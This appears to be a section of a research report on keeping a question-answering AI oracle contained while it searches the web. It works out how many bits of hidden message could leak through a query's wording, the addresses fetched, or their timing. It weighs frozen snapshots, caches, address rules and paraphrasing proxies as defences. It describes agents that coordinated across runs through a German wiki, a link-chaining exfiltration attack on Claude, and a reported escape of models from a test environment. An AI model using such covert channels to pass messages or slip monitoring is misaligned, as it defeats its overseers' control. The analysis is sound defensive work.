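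A trace can be useful without containing any text. TNW describes an agent in the wiki case that contacted an outside counter every few seconds to find out when its run would end. The counter recorded little more than the time of each contact. A second agent later found the last contact and calculated when the first agent's machine had shut down.

Reading the live web undermines limits that apply to one run at a time. Suppose designers allow each run of an oracle to send out no more than 5 bits. If 100 runs add to the same public page, a later run can read up to 500 bits from it. Armstrong and O'Rourke raised the same problem with running several oracles together, but here the designers may believe they have kept the runs separate.

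Their remedy of episodic reward should at least remove the motive, since an oracle that gains only from its own next answer has no reason to help a later one. The agent that posted the figure for Nevada seems to have helped others anyway. It may have expected answers in return that it could use for its own later questions. Willison also suggests that the agents may have been in training, and that this may have taught later agents where to look for the wiki. If runs that used the wiki scored better, training could have reinforced posting to it as well as reading it. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI scored the task, so the case isn't a clean test of episodic reward, but it does suggest that designers shouldn't rely on each run to ignore the others.

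### One-way influence and closed loops

Influence is one-way if the system never sees what its request did. In a closed loop, the system sees the result and can adapt its next request. The difference matters a great deal to a system pursuing a goal, as a small calculation shows.

Suppose an oracle has to predict how many visits a web page will receive next month, and its reward is −(F − o)², where F is the true number and o is its answer. As with the share price earlier, the expected reward for the best answer is minus the variance of F. If the oracle does not interfere, the page gets 4,000 visits on average with a standard deviation of 500, so the expected reward is −500² = −250,000. The oracle also correctly predicts that a certain request has an even chance of deleting the page, which would reduce next month's visits to zero.

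If the oracle sends the request but can't see what happened, its best answer is the average, 2,000. That is far from the truth in both cases, and the variance rises to

½ × 250,000 + 2,000² = 4,125,000.

The expected reward falls to −4,125,000, so the oracle does better by leaving the page alone. If it can reload the page before answering, the calculation changes. It answers 0 if the page has gone, which earns the maximum reward of 0, and 4,000 if the page is still there, which earns −250,000 on average. The expected reward is now −125,000, better than if it had sent nothing. If it can try up to ten times, checking after each attempt, and each attempt has an independent even chance of success, the page survives with probability 1/1,024 and the expected reward rises to about −244. (All this assumes that nobody restores the page, which the moderator of the German wiki would certainly have tried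 to do.)

One-way influence can sometimes raise the oracle's score. The other rule, 2oF − o², favours a higher F, so the oracle can gain blindly by requesting the page over and over. But blind influence works only when the oracle can already predict roughly what its requests will do.

A closed loop also lets an agent find a weak point with far fewer requests. Suppose one website in 1,000 accepts edits by GET, and an agent wants to leave 100 messages. Without feedback, it has to send every message to every site, which takes 100,000 requests. If it can check whether a test edit has appeared, it needs at most 1,000 tests to find the right site and then 100 requests for the messages. The agents in the wiki case spent 11 to 24 May on roughly this kind of search. The "ZZZ" pages also came from a loop, since an agent could choose that name only because it had seen which pages were disappearing.

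The loop can also run through several agents. Agents in the wiki case tried each other's suggestions and posted the results, so an agent could learn what worked without repeating the test. Preventing each agent from reloading pages it has already visited would therefore not be enough if it could still read what the others wrote.

Delay weakens the loop within a single run. Suppose an oracle runs for an hour and sees the web only through a search index that takes a day to register changes. It can't learn from the index what its own requests did, but an oracle that runs the next day can see their effects there.

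## Answering from a frozen copy of the web

With a frozen snapshot, the operator finishes copying web pages before the run begins and serves them from its own machines, so the oracle's queries can't change the pages it reads later. But the oracle can't find pages that the copy leaves out or information newer than the copy.

Researchers already build such copies, mostly to train search agents. They often use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to high scores. This can take millions of searches, and live searches are slow, cost money and give different results from one week to the next. *LiteResearcher* (Qu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small agent on a store of about 32 million pages from more than a million sites, and *HYBRIDRESEARCHER* (Yoon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a store of 21 million documents. An oracle's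 designers could copy most of this setup, but they would have to choose the pages differently.

### Building the store

Building a frozen copy of the web starts with a crawl, in which a program downloads pages from a list of addresses. Qu and colleagues began with about 10 million pages from Wikipedia and other saved sources. A language model wrote factual questions based on pages in the collection. The researchers then sent each question that passed a quality check to a search engine and downloaded the results. Two rounds of about 110,000 searches, each returning roughly 100 results, added 22 million pages. The searches cost about $220, not including downloading or storage.

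Yoon and colleagues relied mainly on pages that others had already collected. They combined the English Wikipedia of June 2026 with part of FineWeb, a cleaned-up version of Common Crawl. The FineWeb pages come from a crawl made in the 26th week of 2025, so they are about a year older than the Wikipedia snapshot. Because the combined collection has no single date, two of its pages may disagree only because one is older.

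Qu and colleagues then cleaned the pages by removing duplicates, converting each page to Markdown (plain text with light formatting marks) and discarding pages of 1,000 characters or fewer. The length limit removes a lot of junk, but also short notices that may contain the fact someone needs.

### Searching and reading the store

The operator then needs an index, because no program can read 32 million pages for every query. A word-based index lists the documents that contain each word. BM25, a common scoring method for such indexes, scores documents higher when they contain the query's words often, gives rare words more weight, and corrects for document length. It finds names and numbers well but misses pages that express the same idea in other words.

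An embedding-based index addresses that weakness. A model turns each text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. It does the same to the query, and the index ranks documents by the angle between the two vectors:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|).

Both stores combine the two kinds of search. Qu and colleagues merge the rankings by a rule called reciprocal rank fusion. If a document d has rank r₁ by words and rank r₂ by meaning, its score is

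1/(k + r₁) + 1/(k + r₂),

where k is a constant, often 60. A page that comes fifth in both rankings scores 2/65 ≈ 0.031. It beats a page that comes first by words and 50th by meaning, which scores 1/61 + 1/110 ≈ 0.025.

The stores differ in how finely they index. Qu and colleagues keep one vector per page, made from its title and a summary. Each vector has 1,024 numbers, so at 4 bytes per number the whole set takes about 131 gigabytes. Indexing every passage separately would make the index about ten times as large, but with one vector per page, a search may miss a detail that the summary leaves out. Yoon and colleagues index passages of up to 500 characters each. Their system first picks 100 candidate documents and then looks for the best passages within them. A second model processes the query and each passage together and reorders the results.

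Finally, a database holds the cleaned text of every page under its original address, and a tool lets the agent use all this like an ordinary search engine. Yoon and colleagues' search tool returns up to 20 results, each with a title, address, date and matching extract. A second tool returns the full text of a page, but only if an earlier search found it. Qu and colleagues found local search much faster, at about 0.15 seconds per search and 0.17 seconds per page, compared with roughly 1.5 and 7.9 seconds for commercial services.

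### What the snapshot removes

The oracle in the earlier example, which sends 20 queries of 8 words each, could convey up to 2,265 bits through its queries and page requests on the live web. With a snapshot, outsiders see none of its searches, so they can distinguish only one outcome, which carries log₂ 1 = 0 bits. This holds for the wording, order, timing and number of queries, so the designers don't have to judge whether a query hides a message or whether several queries together reveal a secret.

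A frozen copy also stops the oracle from influencing the world through its queries. One agent that Qu and colleagues tested on the live web needed the number of days between two dates. It tried several online calculators and wrote the dates into their URLs, which sent the dates to third-party servers. In a snapshot, such a URL matches no stored page, and no outside server receives the request.

The loop with the world is cut too. The oracle that wanted a predictable number of page visits can no longer delete the page, so its expected reward stays at −250,000. For the counterfactual oracle, the queries q stop affecting the outcome F, and the condition that the search tool broke holds again:

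𝔼(F | E, q) = 𝔼(F | E).

This requires that nobody, including the operator's own staff, acts on the queries during an erasure episode. The staff would have to leave the query log unread until F is known.

Snapshots can also reduce contact with the web during training, which involves far more searching than answering a single question. Qu and colleagues counted 45.8 million searches and 27.4 million page requests during LiteResearcher's reinforcement learning. At the running example's ceiling of about 113 bits per query, the searches alone could have carried out about 650 megabytes if sent to the live web. This is a practical concern because the agents that took over the German wiki may have been in training. Before the reinforcement learning, however, LiteResearcher learned from 68,231 recorded runs of another agent, which had searched the live web. A developer who wants no live contact would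 have to replace that stage.

### What still gets in and out

The person who asked still receives the 10-bit answer and can see how long it took. If the oracle can choose to finish in any of 20 minutes, the delay can convey up to log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 more bits, unless the operator releases every answer at a fixed time.

Building the snapshot also reveals information, because the crawler contacts the live web. The company that plans to buy one of four rivals would give away its target if it crawled only that rival's accounts, so it should collect the same material on all four. The oracle must have no say in the crawl, or its choice of pages becomes a new tool channel. Qu and colleagues' method, which turns a model's questions into live searches, would therefore need changing if the oracle itself wrote the questions.

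Prompt injections planted before the crawl stay in the copy. Khodayari and colleagues found them on roughly one page in 120,000, and at that rate a store of 32 million pages would contain about 260. Cleaning the pages could make injections less dangerous if it drops text that a browser wouldn't display, or more dangerous if it keeps that text and removes the page structure that helped models ignore it. An injected instruction can still influence the oracle's answer, but it can no longer make the oracle send data to a website. The operator also has time to scan the whole store in advance, and a page that passes inspection won't change afterwards.

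A store built for training may be unfit for answering real questions. Yoon and colleagues planted fabricated documents in theirs to stop the agent from answering from memory during training. These make up about 2.4 million of the 21 million documents, or 11%. In one of them, Google Photos belongs to an invented company called Jivoka Networks. An oracle that used this store to answer real questions could repeat that as fact, and it would have no live web to check against.

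An offline system can also leak information. An embedding-based search turns each query into a vector, and if an outside company does this for the operator, it receives the query's full text. The tool that reads pages may have the same problem. In *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a live-web agent whose reading tool passes each page and a question about it to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a commercial model. A snapshot that used such a tool would send queries to an outside company even though every page was stored locally. A tool that fetches missing pages from the live web would leak too, and is a cache rather than a frozen copy.

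In a safer design, the machines that hold the snapshot have no route to the internet, and every model runs locally. The store is also read-only, so one run can't leave notes for the next. Runs that share a server could still signal to each other by loading it heavily, the covert channel that Lampson described, but the operator can prevent this by giving each run its own machine. These precautions matter because agents look for gaps, as the ones on the German wiki did.

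### How much accuracy it costs

Published comparisons of stored pages and the live web seem to contradict each other, largely because they measure different things. Some compare an agent trained on stored pages with one trained on the live web. Others take an agent that is already trained and change only what it searches. An oracle that will always work from a snapshot is affected mainly by the gap measured in the second kind of comparison.

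Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProMMSearchAgent*, measured both for an agent that answers questions about images. To measure the effect of use, they took 246 cases in which the agent had run a text search, kept its queries, and replaced the live Google results with results from a local copy of Wikipedia. Accuracy fell from 64.1% to 56.1%, a loss of about 20 questions. The true loss may be smaller, since the agent could not try a different query when the local results were poor. Wikipedia is also a very narrow snapshot of the web, and a broader one might have contained more of the answers.

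*Benchmarking Hybrid Deep Research Across Database Querying and Web Search* (2026) reports a much smaller loss. The test has 380 tasks, each of which needs both a database and a web search. One large model attempted every task eight times with each of two agent programs, on the live web and on a fixed collection. The share of tasks it solved at least once was 2.4 percentage points lower on the fixed collection with one program and 2.9 points lower with the other. The average success rate was between 32.4% and 32.8% in all four conditions. But the questions came from Wikipedia and FineWeb, so they favour the kinds of page that a snapshot is likely to contain. The paper on Deep Research Bench, another test with its own frozen store of web pages, likewise reports that agents performed about as well on the store as on the live web.

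In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) found that a finished model scored higher with a fixed set of saved documents than with a live search service. On ResearchQA, a set of research questions, it scored 72.6 with the saved documents and 65.8 live. On DeepResearchBench, a test of long reports that is separate from Deep Research Bench, it scored 39.9 with the saved documents and 31.7 live. Mei and colleagues explain that the saved documents were highly relevant to the tasks, whereas live results vary in quality. Whoever assembled the documents had therefore already done part of the searching. The model had also trained with the same kind of store. Some of the difference may have nothing to do with searching, because scores on two multiple-choice knowledge tests also fell by about 4 points with live search.

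BrowseComp-Plus gives similar results. It pairs 830 BrowseComp questions with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents to search. The final agent that Yoon and colleagues trained averaged 50.6% on it, compared with 38.9% on BrowseComp with the live web. Before that training, the same model scored 36.5% and 29.6%, respectively. The scores aren't directly comparable, because the live test had 1,266 questions and different tools. Still, searching 100,000 documents chosen to go with the questions is plainly easier than searching the whole web.

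Most of the disagreement probably comes down to coverage. Let c be the share of questions for which the store has the necessary pages. The oracle's accuracy on the snapshot is then

c × a₁ + (1 − c) × a₀,

where a₁ is its accuracy when the pages are there and a₀ its accuracy when they are not. Suppose the oracle gets 60% right on the live web. On the snapshot it gets 66% right when the pages are there, because there is less clutter, and 20% from memory and guesswork when they aren't. The snapshot then matches the live web at c ≈ 0.87. If the store covers every question, the snapshot wins by 6 points, and if it covers only 70%, the snapshot loses by about 8. These numbers are invented, but they show how a hand-picked store can beat the live web while a copy of Wikipedia falls behind it.

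### Whether training offline does harm

In the only controlled comparison, training a model with offline search instead of live search seems to lower its accuracy only slightly. Yan and colleagues trained two versions of their model for one pass through the data, with identical settings except that one searched a local copy of Wikipedia and the other searched Google. The version trained with Wikipedia averaged 48.83% over five tests, 1.88 points below the other, and its tool calls took 457 seconds instead of 6,018. A longer training run could widen or close the accuracy gap. Both versions used saved results for image searches, so even the one trained with Google was partly offline.

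Wan and colleagues drew a more pessimistic conclusion from a table of existing agents of similar size. Three that had trained on static or simulated web data averaged 18.8%, 40.8% and 50.9% over ten tests. Five that had trained on the live web, including two of their own, averaged between 56.6% and 71.1%. However, the agents differed in much more than where their pages came from. The lowest-scoring one, ZeroSearch, had trained on search results made up by a language model, not on a snapshot of the web. Wan and colleagues also raised their own agent from 61.4% to 71.1% while using the live web throughout, by changing the reward, the training algorithm and the data, and by letting it recover from errors during tests. Changes unrelated to the source of pages can therefore matter about as much as the 10.5 points between the best static-trained agent and their own starting version.

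Qu and colleagues' results point the other way. Their agent did its reinforcement learning on the local store, then beat a live-trained agent of the same size in all eight live-search tests. On GAIA, a test of general research tasks, it scored 71.3% against 63.9%. On two of the eight tests, it won only with a tool that summarised its earlier steps. This comparison isn't controlled either, but it suggests that an agent can learn to search well from a broad store. The weak results in Wan and colleagues' table may be due more to narrow or artificial data than to the lack of a live connection.

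| Comparison | What differed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues, use | Search results for the same queries | Live ahead by 8.0 points |
| *Benchmarking Hybrid Deep Research Across Database Querying and Web Search*, use | Search tool for the same model | Live ahead by 2.4 and 2.9 points on tasks solved at least once, level on average |
| Mei and colleagues, use | Search tool for the same model | Stored ahead by 6.8 and 8.2 points |
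| Yoon and colleagues, use | Search tool and set of questions | Stored ahead by 11.7 points |
| Yan and colleagues, training | Search tool during training | Live ahead by 1.88 points |
| Wan and colleagues, training | Whole agents | Live-trained ahead by 5.8 points or more |
| Qu and colleagues, training | Whole agents | Locally trained ahead by 7.4 points on GAIA |

### A historical question

These comparisons barely test freshness, because test designers avoid questions whose answers change. Qu and colleagues, for example, rejected any training question that contained words like "latest" or "currently". They accepted a question about a tennis player's record in finals after a named tournament in 2025, but rejected the same question about his current record. Such rules make scoring fair but exclude the questions on which a snapshot does worst.

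A historical question loses little when an oracle answers it from a frozen copy of the web, because the answer doesn't change. For example, Qu and colleagues used a question about how many days passed between China's first Olympic gold medal in rowing and the release of a film based on a certain novel. The medal came on 17 August 2008 and the film on 29 September 2016, so the answer is 2,965. An oracle needs only a few pages and some arithmetic to find it. The live web was a hazard here, since one online calculator appeared to give 2,983 and the agent had to count the days itself to reject that figure.

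The answers to some questions about the past can still change. Another question from the same tests was how many former US presidents lost an election, ran again and lost again. The answer was two, but a future election could make it three. A snapshot's operator should therefore attach the crawl date to every answer, even when the subject sounds historical.

### A price today

A snapshot of the web can't give today's share price. The best estimate from it is the last price it holds, and the typical error grows with the snapshot's age. If that price is $50 and daily changes are independent with a standard deviation of 2%, the typical error is about 10%, or $5, after 25 trading days and about 20%, or $10, after 100.

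Other facts go stale at very different speeds. If facts of some kind change at random at an average rate of λ per year, the share that is out of date after t years is

1 − e^(−λt).

If half of an oracle's questions concern facts that never change, 30% concern facts that change once every five years on average, and 20% concern facts that change once a month, then about 4% of the stored answers would be out of date after a week, 13% after a month, 23% after six months and 25% after a year. Updating the snapshot every six months instead of every year would gain very little, because the fast-changing facts would already be stale by six months. The operator would have to update it weekly or accept that the oracle can't answer questions about those facts.

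A third option works for prices and other data that come in a standard form. The operator can load the closing prices of every listed company each evening, whether or not anyone plans to ask about them. Outsiders then see the same download every day, and the oracle has no influence over it. This doesn't work for breaking news, because nobody can list in advance all the pages that might matter.

Frequent updates also restore a slow feedback loop between the oracle and the world. If people publish or act on its answers, the next crawl will pick up the effects, and a later run can read them.

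### An obscure page that the crawl missed

A store of 32 million pages is less than 3% of the size of the set of 1.2 billion addresses that Khodayari and colleagues searched in Common Crawl, which itself covers only part of the web. Popular pages are much more likely to be in the store than this percentage suggests, and obscure ones are less likely.

A frozen copy of the web works worst for questions that need several obscure pages. In one of the live tests that Qu and colleagues describe, the agent had to identify an author from six clues, and no single page contained all of them. After ruling out more than 20 people, it searched for the strangest clue, a recurring childhood nightmare about a wolf, and found an interview with the novelist Melissa Marr. If a snapshot had an independent 90% chance of containing each of six necessary pages, it would have a 53% chance of containing all six.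 Even if the snapshot contained the interview, a search might miss it, because an index built from titles and summaries could easily leave out the nightmare.

Yoon and colleagues gave an agent tasks in which it had to find a name on stored web pages and then use it in a database query. In 22.2% of attempts, the name never came up. The figure doesn't separate missing pages from poor searches, and the person who asked the question couldn't tell which had caused the failure.

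Worse, the oracle may get no sign that anything is missing. An embedding-based search returns the nearest pages it has, even when none is relevant. Yoon and colleagues found that their agent mentioned a time limit, the effort already spent or a guess in 82.0% of its wrong answers but only 48.7% of its right ones. An oracle that searches a frozen copy therefore needs the option to answer "undetermined". Adding that option to a list of 1,024 answers barely increases the information an answer can carry, from 10 bits to log₂ 1,025, or about 10.001.

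If the operator fills gaps in the copy by letting the oracle name the pages it needs, each request can leak information to the outside. A request for one of 1,024 missing pages carries 10 bits, as many as the answer itself. People can avoid this by choosing the new pages based on the original question, without seeing the oracle's searches. They will probably miss some pages that the oracle would have requested, particularly in cases like the wolf interview, where the useful search became clear only after many others had failed.

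## Caches and rules that allow only known addresses

A frozen snapshot hides the oracle's searches from outsiders, but it goes out of date and an operator has to build it. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer less drastic arrangements, which rely on stored pages, on a rule about which addresses the system may open, or on both. People may call any of these a read-only cache, though they differ greatly in how much they let out:

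- A strict cache never contacts the web during a run. If a page is missing, the system has to do without it.
- A fetching cache serves its stored copy of a page if it has one, and otherwise downloads the page from the live web.
- An address rule lets the system fetch live pages, but only from addresses that are already known from somewhere else.

During a run, a strict cache protects about as well as a snapshot. The main difference is that the cache's owner keeps updating it, which is harmless as long as the oracle can't influence the updates. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* lists popularity among the factors that affect when a stored page is refreshed. If an oracle's own requests counted towards popularity, the oracle could make the crawler visit a page sooner, and the website's owner would see that visit. This channel would be slow and noisy, but a snapshot doesn't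 have it.

### When a missing page becomes a live request

Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the documentation for the tool its Claude models use to read web pages, describes a cache of downloaded pages. The tool automatically chooses when to use a stored copy instead of requesting the page again. This saves time and reduces traffic to websites, but it does little for secrecy, because the tool still sends a live request for every page that isn't in the cache.

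Suppose an oracle with a fetching cache may write its own addresses. An address that it invents is almost certainly missing from the cache, so the request goes out to the live web with whatever text the oracle put in it. Anthropic's tool rejects addresses longer than 250 characters. If 30 of those characters name the site and each of the other 220 can be any of 64 characters, one request can carry

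220 × log₂ 64 = 1,320 bits,

more than half the ceiling for the entire example with twenty queries. (Anthropic has a separate rule against invented addresses.) It doesn't help if the cache holds 99% of the pages that an honest system would want, since a system with a message to send will ask for one of the others.

The channel remains even if the oracle can open only pages from a list of search results. Suppose the list has ten results and three are missing from the cache. Outsiders can see a request for one of those three or no request, and these four outcomes can carry 2 bits. Without a cache, the choice among ten results could carry 3.32 bits. So a cache with 70% of the pages removes only about 40% of this leak. Live requests can also change the sites they reach, as when GET requests edited the German wiki.

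A fetching cache can also carry signals between runs. When one run opens a page that isn't in the cache, that page will probably load faster for the next run, and Anthropic's tool returns the time of retrieval with each page. Two runs that share a cache could signal through either the loading speed or the retrieval time. A strict cache avoids this if requests leave its contents unchanged.

A fetching cache can allow a leak and still return stale pages. Classmethod's *Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information* describes a case in which Claude insisted that a limit in the chat program Slack was 101 rows and 10,000 characters, when Slack's documentation gave 201 rows and 20,000 characters. The most likely cause was an old copy in the cache.

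The cache server can itself be a weak point. In the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment through a flaw in software commonly used to cache program packages, according to Axios' *Scoop*.

### Products that browse only stored pages

OpenAI sells several forms of cached-only browsing, and its coding agent, Codex, uses one by default. *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex searches an index of web results that OpenAI maintains, and warns users to treat those results as untrusted anyway. If a user gives Codex full access to a computer, the default changes to live search. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company allows its own staff only the cached mode. This suggests that the loss of live search is tolerable for programming, although staff can also let Codex contact some websites by other routes.

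For ChatGPT, there is offline web search, which OpenAI offers to certain organisations such as hospitals, schools and government bodies. If a page isn't in OpenAI's index or cache, ChatGPT can't retrieve it. OpenAI lists many reasons why a page may be missing or old:

- The site blocks crawlers or other automated visitors.
- The page requires a login, or scripts load its content.
- The page is new, or few people visit it.
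- The page lies deep in a site where a crawler has trouble finding it.

OpenAI also does not promise a refresh schedule for any particular page, and the results may not show when it stored a page. It therefore advises against using offline search to prove what a page said at a given time. The missing dates are a disadvantage compared with a snapshot, whose operator can attach the crawl date to every answer.

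When a page is missing, users can upload it or paste its text. That keeps the oracle offline, but a low-bandwidth oracle couldn't ask for a particular page, because its request would be an unvetted message to the user.

Lockdown Mode is a stricter ChatGPT setting for people who handle sensitive data. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* says that browsing in this mode uses only cached content, so no live requests leave the company's controlled network. OpenAI makes a weaker claim about offline web search, which it says reduces the chance that queries reach an outside search provider, depending on how the organisation has configured it. An operator who needs to rule out such queries would have to check the configuration.

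Lockdown Mode removes much more than access to fresh pages. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, it turns off deep research (ChatGPT's feature for long investigations), agent mode and file downloads, and ChatGPT may not show images from the web. These restrictions would make a search tool much less useful to an oracle meant for hard research questions. Caching doesn't require them, since offline web search on its own leaves most other features unchanged.

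In Lockdown Mode, apps the user has connected may still send data out, and an injected instruction can still distort an answer, as it can with a snapshot. The setting doesn't affect Codex, and users can turn it off for a single chat.

Developers who build on OpenAI's models can also choose cache-only search. According to OpenAI's *Web search*, search is live unless the developer sets external_web_access to false. An older version of the search tool ignores this setting and always searches live, so a developer using it could easily believe that the channel was closed when it was open. Blocking the connection and monitoring the traffic is safer than relying on a setting.

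### OpenAI's rule for links

Address rules are meant to let a system read current pages without letting it write private data into an address. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safse when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 2026) describes such a rule for ChatGPT and its agents. They may fetch an address automatically only if an independent crawler has already recorded that exact address. The crawler scans public pages and has no access to users' conversations or accounts, so an address it has found is very unlikely to contain a particular user's secrets. If the crawler hasn't recorded an address, the agent has to try another site, or the user sees a warning and decides whether to open the link.

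OpenAI considered using a list of trusted sites and concluded that it wasn't enough. Many legitimate websites redirect visitors to other sites, so if a filter checks only the first site, an attacker can use a trusted one to forward the request, and the data in it, to their own server. A strict list would also block many harmless pages, and frequent false alarms teach people to click through warnings without reading them. Matching the exact address deals with both problems fairly well. An address containing new private text fails the match even on a famous site, and an obscure page passes if the crawler has seen it.

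The Vanderbilt University case shows another weakness of trusted-site lists. A university's news site would be on most such lists, yet agents' queries became public through its visitor statistics. The agents probably added their queries to the address, in which case the exact-address rule would have blocked the requests. An edit with new text also needs a new address, so the rule would probably have stopped most of the edits to the German wiki too, where the GET-only rule failed.

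OpenAI claims only that the rule keeps an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the address. The rule doesn't make a page's content trustworthy, remove harmful instructions from it, or stop a site from trying to manipulate visitors. OpenAI therefore treats the rule as one of several defenses.

The rule also has to be applied everywhere. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a security researcher who reported this type of leak to OpenAI in early 2023 writes that the company introduced a first check in December 2023 but left it out of some products, including its Mac and iPhone apps. The researcher considers incomplete adoption a continuing risk.

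### Anthropic's rule and its gap

Anthropic's fetch tool may open an address that appeared in a user's message, in search results or in the output of a tool that the developer runs, but not one that the model composed. Willison (2025) noted an early version of this rule in September 2025, when Anthropic was already warning of "residual risk". Developers who worry about leaks can also limit the number of fetches, restrict them to chosen sites or turn the tool off.

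A rule that allows only known addresses needs no crawler, and the system can open a page published a minute ago as soon as a search finds it. But the rule is only as reliable as the sources of those addresses. For example, if a developer's own tool returns text that the model wrote, the rule could treat an address the model invented as known.

At first, the rule also allowed links found in pages the tool had already fetched. *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, July 2026) describes how Ayush Paul exploited this. A malicious site could offer Claude a series of links and persuade it to spell out private information through the ones it followed. This did not break the rule, because Claude never composed an address itself. Paul obtained a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and has since fixed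 it by stopping the tool from following links in fetched pages.

With this fix, an agent has to find a linked page through a search or ask the user for the address before it can read the page. In the running example, choosing one of ten links carries 3.32 bits and a new query carries up to 104. The fix protects users against people who own malicious websites, but it may well increase the amount of information the search provider receives.

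### How much a choice of address can carry

Paul's attack used a channel that every address rule leaves open. A rule can stop a system from writing text into an address, but the system still chooses which permitted address to fetch. A choice among N known addresses carries up to log₂ N bits per fetch, so an observer who owns 64 of them can receive up to 6 bits each time. The system and the observer only need to agree on a number for each page. Two fetches can carry up to 12 bits, which is enough to reveal an oracle's 10-bit answer.

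Owning enough pages isn't hard. Embrace The Red points out that a larger blog probably already has 36 pages in OpenAI's index, enough to assign one to each letter and digit, and that an attacker could prepare thousands. A search tool that returns ten results at a time doesn't limit N to 10, because the system can change its query to bring up different pages.

Embrace The Red suggests two ways to make this harder. The operator could store each response for a few minutes, so that a repeated fetch never reaches the website, or forbid the system to open the same address twice in a session. The table shows how much a ban on repeats would remove over 20 fetches.

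| Known pages the observer owns | Bits per fetch | 20 fetches, repeats allowed | Up to 20 fetches, no repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 20 bits | 2.3 bits |
| 36 | 5.2 | 103 bits | 94 bits |
| 64 | 6 | 120 bits | 115 bits |
| 1,024 | 10 | 200 bits | just under 200 bits |

The ban works very well against an observer with two pages, who can see only five outcomes: no visit, a visit to either page alone, or visits to both in either order. It hardly affects an observer with 64 pages, against whom scrambling the order helps more. If 20 different pages out of the 64 were opened in random order, the set of pages would still convey about 54 bits, less than half of the 115. However, it is hard to shuffle the requests of an agent that uses what it has just read to decide what to read next.

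Still, the drop from 1,320 bits per request to 6 makes it much slower to steal a password or a whole document, which is the problem OpenAI set out to solve. It helps less when the oracle's secret is small. Suppose the oracle of the company that plans to buy one of four rivals opens one rival's annual report. The address is public, a crawler has certainly recorded it, and it contains none of the user's data, so the request passes every address rule. If the rival recognises the visitor, it may learn that it is the target.

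### The query is still live

Address rules restrict which pages a system can open but don't change its search query. Codex, for example, has had an "indexed" mode since June 2026. Vaughan (2026), in *Indexed Web Search*, explains that searches in this mode run live, but the agent can open only pages whose addresses OpenAI's servers have approved. Users can narrow the approved set to sites they choose, but they can't add addresses to it.

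Vaughan recommends the mode to programmers who now use the cache and sometimes switch to live search for recent information. It suits them because they worry mainly about malicious pages containing instructions for the agent, and the mode stops the agent from opening arbitrary pages. But Vaughan notes that the short extracts in search results can also contain such instructions.

For an oracle, indexed mode is worse than the strict cache. The twenty-query example already assumes an address rule, since the oracle can open only pages from its search results. The ceiling there is 2,265 bits, of which about 2,198, or 97%, come from the wording and timing of the queries. A list of trusted sites doesn't reduce the 2,198 bits. OpenAI's search tool lets developers limit results to up to 100 chosen sites, but the system still writes the query.

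## Paraphrasing queries to destroy hidden messages

In the twenty-query example, the wording of the queries accounts for 2,080 of the 2,265 bits. A query proxy can reduce this part by rewriting each query, before it reaches the search engine, to request the same information in different words.

### Meaning and form

Steganography hides a message inside something that looks innocent, such as a letter, a picture or a search query. Unlike encryption, which makes a message unreadable, it conceals that there is a message at all. The queries "size of the firm's pension deficit" and "how big are the firm's pension debts" have the same meaning but different wording, so two parties with an agreed code can use the choice between them to send a bit.

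Rewriting is an old countermeasure. During the Second World War, a US postal censor changed a telegram from "father is dead" to "father is deceased". The recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?", which suggests the choice of word had mattered.

Anwar and colleagues sort hidden signals by whether they are in a text's formatting, its choice of words and sentence structure, or its meaning, such as which facts it mentions. An ordinary program can strip odd spacing, capitals and look-alike characters from a query. Removing a signal from the wording requires something that understands language. A signal in the meaning survives any rewrite that preserves what the query means.

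In symbols, let M be the meaning of the oracle's query, W its form and Y the query that the proxy sends. The information that Y carries about the original splits into two parts:

I(M,W;Y) = I(M;Y) + I(W;Y|M).

A perfect paraphraser reduces the second term to zero, because its output depends only on the meaning. The first term remains.

### How a paraphrasing proxy works

1. The oracle passes its query to the proxy, which is its only route to the search engine.
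2. A simple program removes unusual characters and formatting, and refuses queries above a length limit.
3. A separate model that the operator trusts restates the information need in its own words. It can also read the user's question, so that it can drop details that have nothing to do with it.
4. The proxy sends the new version and discards the old one, apart from any copy in the operator's log.
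5. The proxy returns the results to the oracle without showing it the rewritten query.

The last step makes it harder for the oracle to test which codes get through. It can still guess something from the results.

The model in the third step has to reword the query so that an observer can't recover the original wording. If it swaps each word for a fixed synonym, an observer can swap them back. It should either choose at random among wordings with the same meaning or always use one standard wording for each meaning.

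The paraphraser must also be unable to read the hidden code, or must remove any code it can read. A paraphraser that can read the code may treat the message as content and reproduce it. A copy of the oracle would be a particularly bad choice, since it might well be able to read the code. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, recommend a weaker model because rewording a text is often easier than composing it. They warn that this could fail if the best models become far more capable than the best model that is unable to hide messages, because the weaker model might not understand the text it was rewriting. Search queries are short and mostly simple, so this problem is probably milder for them than for long technical answers.

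### How much survived in 2023

The usual test of a paraphraser comes from the same paper. Roger and Greenblatt thought that the models of the time were unlikely to be hiding their reasoning on their own, so they built the strongest encoders they could and measured how much hidden information survived paraphrasing. An encoder received a question and a random string of bits, and had to answer the question while hiding the string in its answer. GPT-3.5-Turbo then paraphrased the answer, and a decoder tried to recover the string. A judge scored the answers before and after paraphrasing, because a paraphraser is useful only if it preserves the quality of the text.

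They tested six kinds of encoder on 256 general instructions and 254 mathematics problems. Some were adapted from watermarking, which marks a model's text so that a program can recognise it later. Others asked a model, in some cases GPT-4, to hide the message. Several could hide multiple bits per answer with no noticeable loss of quality. After paraphrasing, almost all conveyed fewer than 2 bits per answer, which gives the paper's main result of at most 3 bits per kilobyte of text.

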